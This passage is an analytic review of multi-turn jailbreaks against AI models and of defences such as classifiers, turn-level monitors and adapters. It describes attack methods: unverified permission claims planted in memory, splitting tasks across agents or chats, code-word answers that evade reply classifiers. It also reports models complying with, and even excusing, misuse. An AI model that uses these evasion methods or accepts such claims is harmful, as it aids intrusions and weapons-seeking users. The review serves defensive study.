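*Keep going bro, you've got this* (Cisco Talos, August 2026) provides much better evidence about deliberate misuse. Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, collected files that AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave on the computers where they run, including users' prompts. Hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Unlike hired testers, the hackers had their own aims and didn't expect researchers to read what they wrote.

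Talos found that most of the time, the user claimed to be allowed to do something and the model complied. Some users said they owned the equipment. Others described the work as a capture-the-flag contest (a hacking game played on systems set up for it) or a bug bounty, in which a company pays people who report flaws in its software. The models often accepted these claims without verification. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

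This is evidence against the idea that real misuse depends on skilled steering over many turns. But it may apply mainly to computer security, where permission matters unusually much. Probing a server for weaknesses is ordinary work with the owner's consent and can be a crime without it, so a claim of consent is relevant even though the model can't check it. By contrast, no claim of ownership would make instructions for a biological weapon acceptable.

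Some of the claims of permission were probably true. One user had given the model a list of the systems it was authorized to test, the systems that were off limits and the payment for each class of flaw. The model cooperated, and Talos judged that the user seemed to be a legitimate researcher. A model that ignored all claims of permission would not have helped this user.

The responses varied a great deal, even for the same user:

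| Project | What the user told the model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Security tests on Brazilian websites | The site or server was the user's own | Password attacks went ahead in some sessions, but in another the model refused to run an exploit without written authorization |
| Access to live camera streams | The work was a capture-the-flag contest | The model found recordings that anyone could open without an account |
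| A novice's search for flaws to report | The work was for a bug bounty | The model often asked for proof of authorization, but sometimes repeating the claim was enough |
| Attacks on apps inside Telegram | The model was "Alex, a black-hat pentester" | The model objected, and the user switched to an uncensored one |
| A chatbot for defrauding people | All targets were "pre-approved" | The user assembled the chatbot, along with tools for scanning and for storing stolen credentials |

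In the fraud case, the user had written the claim into the model's memory, a store of notes that the software adds to every new conversation. Each conversation therefore began with the permission already in place.

Talos doesn't say how many logs it collected or count how often each tactic worked, so "most of the time" is an impression, though one based on close reading. The sample also includes only attackers careless enough to expose their files. If half of all attackers relied on plain claims and half on careful steering, and 2% of the first group but only 0.1% of the second exposed their logs, about 95% of the recovered logs would contain plain claims. The logs are proof that simple methods often work, but not that skilled attackers use nothing else.

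Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) analyzes logs from the infrastructure behind an intrusion into bodies linked to the Mexican government. The logs included jailbreak attempts and repeated revisions of the prompts sent to Claude. The campaign collected about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data.

### Two conversations in which the model changed its position

One user in the Talos logs wanted tools for a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server with traffic from many machines. The user said they were testing protection they had built for their home network. After some questions about the target, the model wrote the tools. The user then complained that bots weren't connecting properly and mentioned Android TVs. The user seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model started objecting and didn't stop when the user insisted that the devices were their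 own virtual machines.

In this conversation, the model became more inclined to refuse as each request for help with a fault revealed more about the user's purpose, the opposite of what happens in a successful Crescendo attack. That fits Husieva and Alvarez's finding that harmful conversations became easier to recognize over successive turns. But in this case the model had already supplied the basic tools before it refused.

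In another conversation, the model conceded more than the user did. The user planned to message a huge collection of old email addresses to find out which still worked, and asked whether this was legal. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent" and distinguished it from cleaning up a company's own mailing list. The user challenged this on legal grounds. The model conceded the general point but kept its main objection, that the messages would mislead people who had never had an account. The user then claimed that the addresses came from former members of their own site, and the model dropped the objection.

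The model even suggested an excuse the user hadn't offered, that the names of other companies on the data files were just internal labels. Cisco Talos had good reason to doubt the claim, because the user had elsewhere described the same files as other companies' customers and the site had a documented history of collecting people's contacts without their consent.

The legal argument moved the model only a little, while an unverified claim of fact reversed its conclusion. The model erred by explaining away contrary evidence it had just been discussing. One conversation can't show how often this happens, and Talos presumably picked it because it was striking.

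### Splitting work into harmless-looking pieces

Some attackers avoided objections by never showing the model the whole task. Talos found users who spread risky work over several sessions and files. The most developed example was Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran intrusions unattended. It divided the work among more than a dozen specialized agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks using software tools) and gave none of them the full objective. Its instructions also used neutral verbs instead of openly hostile ones. Its operators broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no evidence that the models had objected.

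In November 2025, Anthropic described similar tactics in its account of an espionage campaign whose operators split their work into innocent-looking tasks for its model Claude. Anthropic could draw on conversations that outsiders can't inspect, which also makes its account hard for them to check.

Each request looks harmless in both splitting and gradual steering. In gradual steering, the model's earlier replies help produce the forbidden reply, whereas in splitting the user combines answers from chats that don't influence each other. For example, a library reader might ask in one chat which novels are out for repair and in another which novels are set in a harbor town. *The Salt Ledger* is the only title on both lists, so the reader can identify it even though the assistant never recommends it.

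A model that had learned to resist being influenced by its own earlier replies could still be vulnerable to an attacker who splits a harmful task across separate conversations. A monitor that checks one conversation at a time might also miss the attack, since each conversation could be harmless on its own. Detecting it would require connecting the conversations, and an attacker can make that harder by using several accounts or several companies' models.

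### The *Wall Street Journal* investigation

On July 25, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons (CybersecAsia, *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*, 2026). The questions followed an upgrade to the chatbot in the summer of 2025. The newspaper's sources included current and former AI company employees, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons (Pearl, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, 2026).

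Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. Employees described some of the instructions as simple enough for a high school student. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. It banned the accounts but didn't notify the authorities. It says it notifies them when a threat is credible.

"Hundreds" is a count of users, and it can't be converted into a success rate without knowing how many people asked, how many of them the model refused and how many got an answer they could have used. ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's account of the *WSJ* investigation. If 500 users had each sent 20 such prompts over a year, that would be about one prompt in 91 million. Such prompts may therefore be very rare, but one correct answer to someone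 who would misuse it could matter more than the average.

The count also probably leaves out some of the most relevant cases, because successful gradual steering would tend to avoid detection. It depends on conversations that OpenAI detected or otherwise learned about, and Pearl notes that the newspaper doesn't fully explain how OpenAI learned about them.

People put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and those familiar with the conversations couldn't tell whether the users were seriously trying to make weapons or only testing the chatbots' limits. Antena 3 reported that ChatGPT answered its users patiently and step by step. This suggests that some exchanges were long, but not that users had to persist to overcome a refusal.

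Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* reports that by 2024, OpenAI's internal testing had shown that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance. The finding is significant because OpenAI has the best access to the model. However, without a comparison with repeated single prompts, the result could also be due to the extra attempts rather than to steering.

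Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* describes the best-known example in the coverage, in which a user got past a refusal by asking for the forbidden recipe the way a grandmother used to read it at bedtime. The user changed the framing of the request, and a user could do that in a first message.

Cisco's researchers used gradual steering to get potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Amy Chang told a newspaper that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. The results show that the method could still work on major chatbots, but the number of turns doesn't measure how often it succeeds. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) gives a success rate of 88% in its headline. That figure matches the highest rate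 in Cisco's test of 15 models, achieved against a version of Grok, so it shouldn't be read as the rate for biological questions to the three chatbots.

According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as high-risk in biology at release but lowered the rating that fall, even though employees had kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because health researchers relied on them. Anthropic's stricter limits reportedly interfered with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's work on a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.

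*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes OpenAI research suggesting that someone would need to question a model for weeks or months to develop a biological weapon. OpenAI has argued that this makes detection feasible and gives it time to intervene. A long series of questions leaves more evidence than a single prompt, but this helps only if the company connects the questions. The Hephaestus operators had already shown how to divide a job among agents, giving each one no information about the other parts.

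## Trials of defences

Almost every conversation on a public service is harmless, so a defence against steering mostly screens people who aren't attacking anything. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are hostile, and its monitor catches 90% of the hostile ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The monitor raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so about one alarm in 112 is real.

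If *p* is the share of conversations that are hostile, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The table keeps the catch rate at 90% and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| Harmless conversations flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
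| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

Catching every attack instead of 90% would catch only ten more. Reducing false alarms helps far more, and so does choosing a mild response to an alarm. A service could perhaps withhold one reply from each of 9,999 innocent users, but it could hardly ban them all or report them to the police.

### Training on multi-turn attacks

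The most direct defence is to train the model on multi-turn attacks. The developer must choose which turns the model should learn to handle differently, because a model that learns to refuse only the last request may still answer all the requests that lead up to it.

*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) separates the last step of a successful attack, which produces the harmful content, from earlier "latent-risk" steps that prepare for it. The researchers rewrote the model's replies to both kinds of step and trained the model to prefer the rewrites. Including the earlier steps in training reduced the success of both multi-turn and single-turn attacks more than leaving them out did, and the model kept its general abilities.

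In the library, this would mean teaching the assistant to be careful when a reader asks for a story about a bookkeeper, as well as when the reader asks for a similar title. But many readers who ask for such a story want nothing more, and tests of general ability don't measure how often a model has become wary of these innocent requests.

*TRACE* (2026) trains a model to reason about the whole dialogue before it replies. The model picks out suspicious cues, scores two competing hypotheses about the conversation and chooses an action that fits the user's apparent intent. The training data contain one example for each turn, including the dialogue up to that point, so the model is trained to decide both early and late in a conversation.

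A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and train a separate moderator to warn it. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a moderator trained on human-labeled dialogues and reports that it reduced attack success by 51.2% with little change in the model's abilities. If that is a relative reduction, an attack that succeeded 80% of the time would still succeed about 39% of the time.

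Many-shot jailbreaking appears to rely on the same mechanism as useful learning from examples, so training can't simply teach a model to ignore earlier context. Fine-tuning against contrary examples preserved in-context learning in one small model, so the vulnerability and the useful learning can be separated to some extent, but nobody has shown how far.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

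Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) placed two classifiers around a model, one to read the user's prompt and one to read the model's reply. Both were trained on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written description of what the model may and may not help with. The original system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in later testing. An attacker could scatter the parts of a harmful request through a long harmless text and have the model reassemble them. An attacker could also get the model to answer in code words, which a classifier that checked only the replies could miss. For example, the library's reader might establish that "the harbor book" means *The Salt Ledger*, and the assistant could then recommend "the harbor book"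 without the classifier flagging it.

These techniques also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. The difference between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

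Anthropic's solution was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the preceding conversation and keeps checking as the model writes. The first version cost 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced. Anthropic then added a cheaper classifier that reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

In the final version, the first classifier is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the protected model's own activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

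Training the probe was difficult because each training exchange had a single label, harmful or harmless, while the probe has to give a score after every token. A harmful exchange often begins with harmless text, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for correctly scoring that text as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger it.

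Paid testers then looked for a single jailbreak that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability in the table if it got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Testers' queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
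|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is much clearer than the improvement in security. At the first system's rate of discovery, testers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none if the queries were independent. The final system may well be safer than the first, but a single discovery can't establish that it is safer than the two in between.

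In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, no tester found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty program found such attacks on the two-stage version, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the final system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. It is a rate per query rather than per conversation. If each query in a harmless 20-turn conversation had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about 1% of such conversations would have at least one, which is the rate in the calculation above.

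The main results also don't separate gradual steering from other jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the activations for the same harmful reply looked more harmless at the end of a Crescendo conversation, so a probe could miss it. The second classifier uses text rather than activations, but it receives only the exchanges that the probe passes on.

### Blocking at the turn that completes the harm

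When an attack is made of innocent-looking messages, the timing of a monitor's intervention also matters. Blocking the conversation at the first mention of a sensitive subject will turn away students and professionals, but if the monitor waits for an openly harmful request, the attacker may already have enough information.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define the right moment as the first turn at which delivering the model's reply would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful goal. In symbols:

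t* = the smallest t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1

Here *g* is the goal, and xₜ is everything the service has delivered so far, plus the user's latest message and the pending reply. Suff is 1 if xₜ would be enough for a capable person to achieve *g*, and 0 otherwise. In a harmless conversation, Suff is always 0, so t* is infinite.

The definition depends on the model's replies as well as the user's questions. When the library's reader asks for a novel like the bookkeeper story, the assistant might list three permitted titles, and the monitor should let the conversation continue. If the reply instead includes *The Salt Ledger*, the monitor should block it before the reader sees it. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't distinguish the two cases.

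Shen and colleagues built a monitor called TurnGate from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It reads the conversation and the pending reply, then passes or blocks the reply. To create training data, they had an automated attacker pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, going back whenever an approach failed. They also created conversations about 400 harmless goals with similar technical vocabulary. Each goal had 20 conversations, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless ones.

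Training rewarded TurnGate for letting through the early turns of an attack and blocking exactly at t*. It penalized TurnGate for blocking harmless conversations, missing t* or blocking too early. The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on goals that were not in the training data.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at t* |
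|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the whole exchange | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on one label per conversation | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Llama Guard caused almost no false alarms because it let almost everything through. GPT-5.2, a much more capable model that read the whole exchange, is the more useful comparison. It blocked about as many harmless conversations as TurnGate but missed more than four times as many attacks, so access to the history was not enough without training on when to block.

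TurnGate had a false-alarm rate of 16.6% in this test, where the harmless conversations deliberately resembled attacks. That rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic. It should be much lower for conversations about things like recipes and holiday plans, but the test doesn't show by how much.

When the automated attacker could react to TurnGate's blocks, it succeeded 26% of the time with one round of five attempts and almost 68% with five rounds. Against the best rival monitor, it succeeded about 77% of the time after five rounds. TurnGate was also weaker on subjects outside its training. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity.

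Wei and colleagues, who measured how much of an attack's history is needed to repeat it, also tested whether TurnGate needs its elaborate training signal. In the original training, the signal for each decision is the sum of the rewards at that turn and every later one. They cut the sum off after *K* later turns:

signal at turn i = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + rᵢ₊ₖ

When *K* is zero, each decision is trained only on the reward from its own turn, though TurnGate still reads the full conversation. At the original blocking threshold, longer sums of rewards generally gave better results. But after the team used separate data to choose a suitable threshold for each version, the version with *K* at zero performed almost as well as the one with the full sum. Most of the apparent benefit of longer sums came from where the scores fell relative to the original threshold.

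### A detector that failed on real conversations

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, show how badly a threshold can fail when a monitor moves from test data to real users. They studied GradSafe, a detector for single prompts that works before the model has written anything. GradSafe attaches a compliant opening such as "Sure" to the user's text and calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions, so the score is:

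score = cosine similarity (gradient for this text, average gradient for known harmful prompts)

The researchers applied this to conversations by scoring every run of one or more consecutive user messages and keeping the highest score. They tested it on the 537 successful human attacks that Scale AI's team had published.

Given three messages at a time, the detector separated the attacks from 183 artificial conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC fell to 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak attempts, but these are unlikely to account for most of the alarms.

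The next table gives the AUROC against the real conversations, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| User messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Seven | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, adding history made the detector worse, probably because the harmless messages diluted the signal from the suspicious one. On Qwen, using all the messages gave the best result, though still a poor one. Husieva and Alvarez had found that full context generally made harmful conversations easier to recognize in a model's activations. They used a different signal and different harmless conversations, so there may be no single best amount of history for a detector to use.

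GradSafe did worse than chance on Crescendo because the attacker's messages looked more harmless than ordinary people's. The messages are polite and formal, and the harmful content appears in the model's replies, which GradSafe does not check. Crescendo was not designed to evade GradSafe.

Even the best setting, one message at a time on Llama, caught only 51% of the human attacks at a 10% false alarm rate. At those rates, a million conversations that included 100 hostile ones would produce 51 true alarms and 99,990 false ones.

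### Judging a reply without its history

A conversation may make a harmful reply seem acceptable, so one proposed defence, known as a *cold eval*, has a second model rate how dangerous each reply looks without the conversation. The service would track these ratings from turn to turn and compare them with the main system's in-context safety judgments. A growing gap would suggest that the conversation is distorting those judgments, and could trigger a more careful check.

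In the library example, the second model would receive only the list of forbidden titles and the sentence recommending *The Salt Ledger*. It would detect the broken rule immediately because its input would not include anything about the bookkeeper or the harbor.

The proposal comes without an experiment, and earlier evidence is mixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues provide some support, since their fixed reply looked more harmful when they removed the conversation before it. But code words defeated Anthropic's reply classifier because it lacked the context. A reader who had renamed *The Salt Ledger* "the harbor book" would get past an evaluation of the reply alone in the same way.

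False alarms could also be frequent, because a correct answer to a toxicologist or a security engineer may look alarming out of context. A cold eval therefore makes more sense as a supplement to an exchange classifier than as a replacement, and each would cover a weakness of the other. Because the ratings would accumulate without an immediate refusal, an attacker would learn less from each attempt.

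### Misleading the attacker's judge

Many automated attackers use a judge model's score for each reply to decide what to write next. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to corrupt that score with a defense that rewrites every reply to look more harmful to a judge while keeping its meaning. The attacker may then stop too early because the score wrongly indicates success, or continue in an unpromising direction.

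The rewriter is a small model trained on pairs of replies that have the same meaning but different harmfulness scores. A second program rejects any rewrite that changes the original's meaning.

Gong and colleagues tested five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o with 159 HarmBench requests. They judged success by the model's original reply at the end of each attack, so the rewriting couldn't skew the results.

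| Defense | Crescendo success | Average over five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| TCA, which tracks risk over the conversation | 76.1% | 54.2% |
| NBF, which tracks the state of the dialogue | 75.5% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard | 71.1% | 48.1% |
| Qwen Guard | 54.7% | 40.4% |
| D-Judge | 12.0% | 8.6% |

Surprisingly, TCA and NBF reduced attack success less than two guard models that judge turns separately. The comparison doesn't include false alarms, so the guard models may have done better partly by blocking more. Another possible reason is that a monitor loses information when it condenses a conversation into one number, a common design that *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticizes. For example, if a monitor averages risk across turns, nine turns at 0.1 and one at 0.9 score 0.18, which is lower than ten mildly sensitive turns at 0.2.

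Much of D-Judge's success comes from attackers stopping too soon. X-Teaming, the attack that resisted the defence best, succeeded 73.0% of the time without it and 17.0% with it. When X-Teaming continued after a perfect score, its success rate against the defence rose to 30.8%. Warning the judge that replies might have been rewritten didn't help the attacker, but switching to GPT-5.4 as the judge, with a four-point scale, did. X-Teaming then succeeded 34.8% of the time with the defence and 65.2% without it.

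D-Judge probably offers little protection against human attackers. Its rewrite keeps the reply's meaning, so a person can still read the reply and see how far the attack has got, as Scale AI's human attackers did. Gong and colleagues also expect D-Judge to fail against an attacker who first perfects the messages on another model.

The rewriter processes every reply, so the defence also affects ordinary users. The average score on MT-Bench fell from 8.99 to 8.34, although that may exaggerate the damage because the test relies on a judge model. Scores for following precise instructions hardly changed. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and averages 1.5 attempts in normal use, which would add about 2.4 seconds to a 300-token reply. A service would also have to run its own filters on the original text, because rewritten replies look more harmful to those filters too.

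### Changing the model while it runs

Safety instructions in a system prompt may lose influence as the conversation grows. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested this in *Constitutional Adapters* by inserting long passages from ordinary books between the system prompt and an attack. With enough text in between, the model resisted the attack less well than it did without a safety prompt.

Their alternative is a small add-on that affects the model at every token. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations in which an AI follows the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have. They trained one add-on on these documents and another on a similar collection based on a neutral handbook about careful work. Subtracting the second from the first removes what the two collections have in common, such as their style:

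new weights = old weights + α × (constitution add-on − control add-on)

The number α sets how strongly the method changes the model's weights. Another version changes the activations instead, and adjusts the strength of the change based on the model's input. None of the training documents contained a harmful request or a jailbreak.

On Qwen3.5-4B, the constitution add-ons alone raised the rate of successful defense against Crescendo and ActorAttack by about 15 percentage points, and the subtracted versions raised it by about 30. Steering with a simple refusal direction, the usual activation steering method for this purpose, raised it by less than a third as much as the subtracted versions did.

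The subtracted versions also raised the model's refusal rate by 10 to 18 points on two tests that use harmless requests to provoke unnecessary refusals. The refusal direction caused a similar increase, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain the subtracted versions' much larger gain against multi-turn attacks. The model also got worse at coding and using software tools, while its general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

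An operator can change α during a conversation, which suits a service with many false alarms. The operator could temporarily give the 9,999 innocent users in the earlier calculation a somewhat more cautious model instead of cutting them off. But the evidence so far comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the effects were smaller and less consistent in the three other model families that Lowet and Kurzeja tried.

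### Intent spread over separate chats

All the monitors described above judge one conversation at a time. An attacker who needs six pieces of information could ask for three in one chat and three in another. Neither chat would contain enough information for the goal, so under Shen and colleagues' definition t* would be infinite in both, and a perfect version of TurnGate would let both continue.

To detect an attack spread across several chats, a service would have to examine a user's chats together, which could cause new false alarms. For example, a chemistry student may collect many sensitive-looking facts over a year. A user with 50 chats has 1,225 pairs of chats. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.01% of pairs, independently of one another, it would flag about 12% of such users. The service would also have to keep and analyse more of people's private conversations.

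None of these trials measured how well a defence could link one person's separate chats, which would be even harder if an attacker used several accounts or AI companies.

### Attackers who know the defense

An attacker can adapt by rewording a message after a refusal, or by studying how a defense works and designing a new attack around it. Testing against the first kind of attacker is weak evidence of how a defense will perform against the second. The test of TurnGate used a program that changed course after each block but didn't exploit the details of TurnGate's design. Sheta and colleagues explicitly excluded attackers who try to lower the gradient score. The history of Anthropic's classifiers is a better guide to what happens over time, because the first version did well in its original tests but further testing exposed the weaknesses that led to its replacement.

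Combining defenses can make it harder for attackers to adapt, provided the defenses fail in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and external classifier were more independent than those of two external classifiers. Gong and colleagues found that D-Judge and circuit breakers worked better together than either did alone.

The benefit of using more than one monitor depends on how the service combines their verdicts. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of attacks, wrongly flag 1% of harmless conversations and make independent mistakes. In a million conversations, of which 100 are hostile, they catch 99 of the hostile ones and raise about 19,900 false alarms if either monitor can raise an alarm alone. If both must agree, they catch 81 and raise about 100 false alarms.
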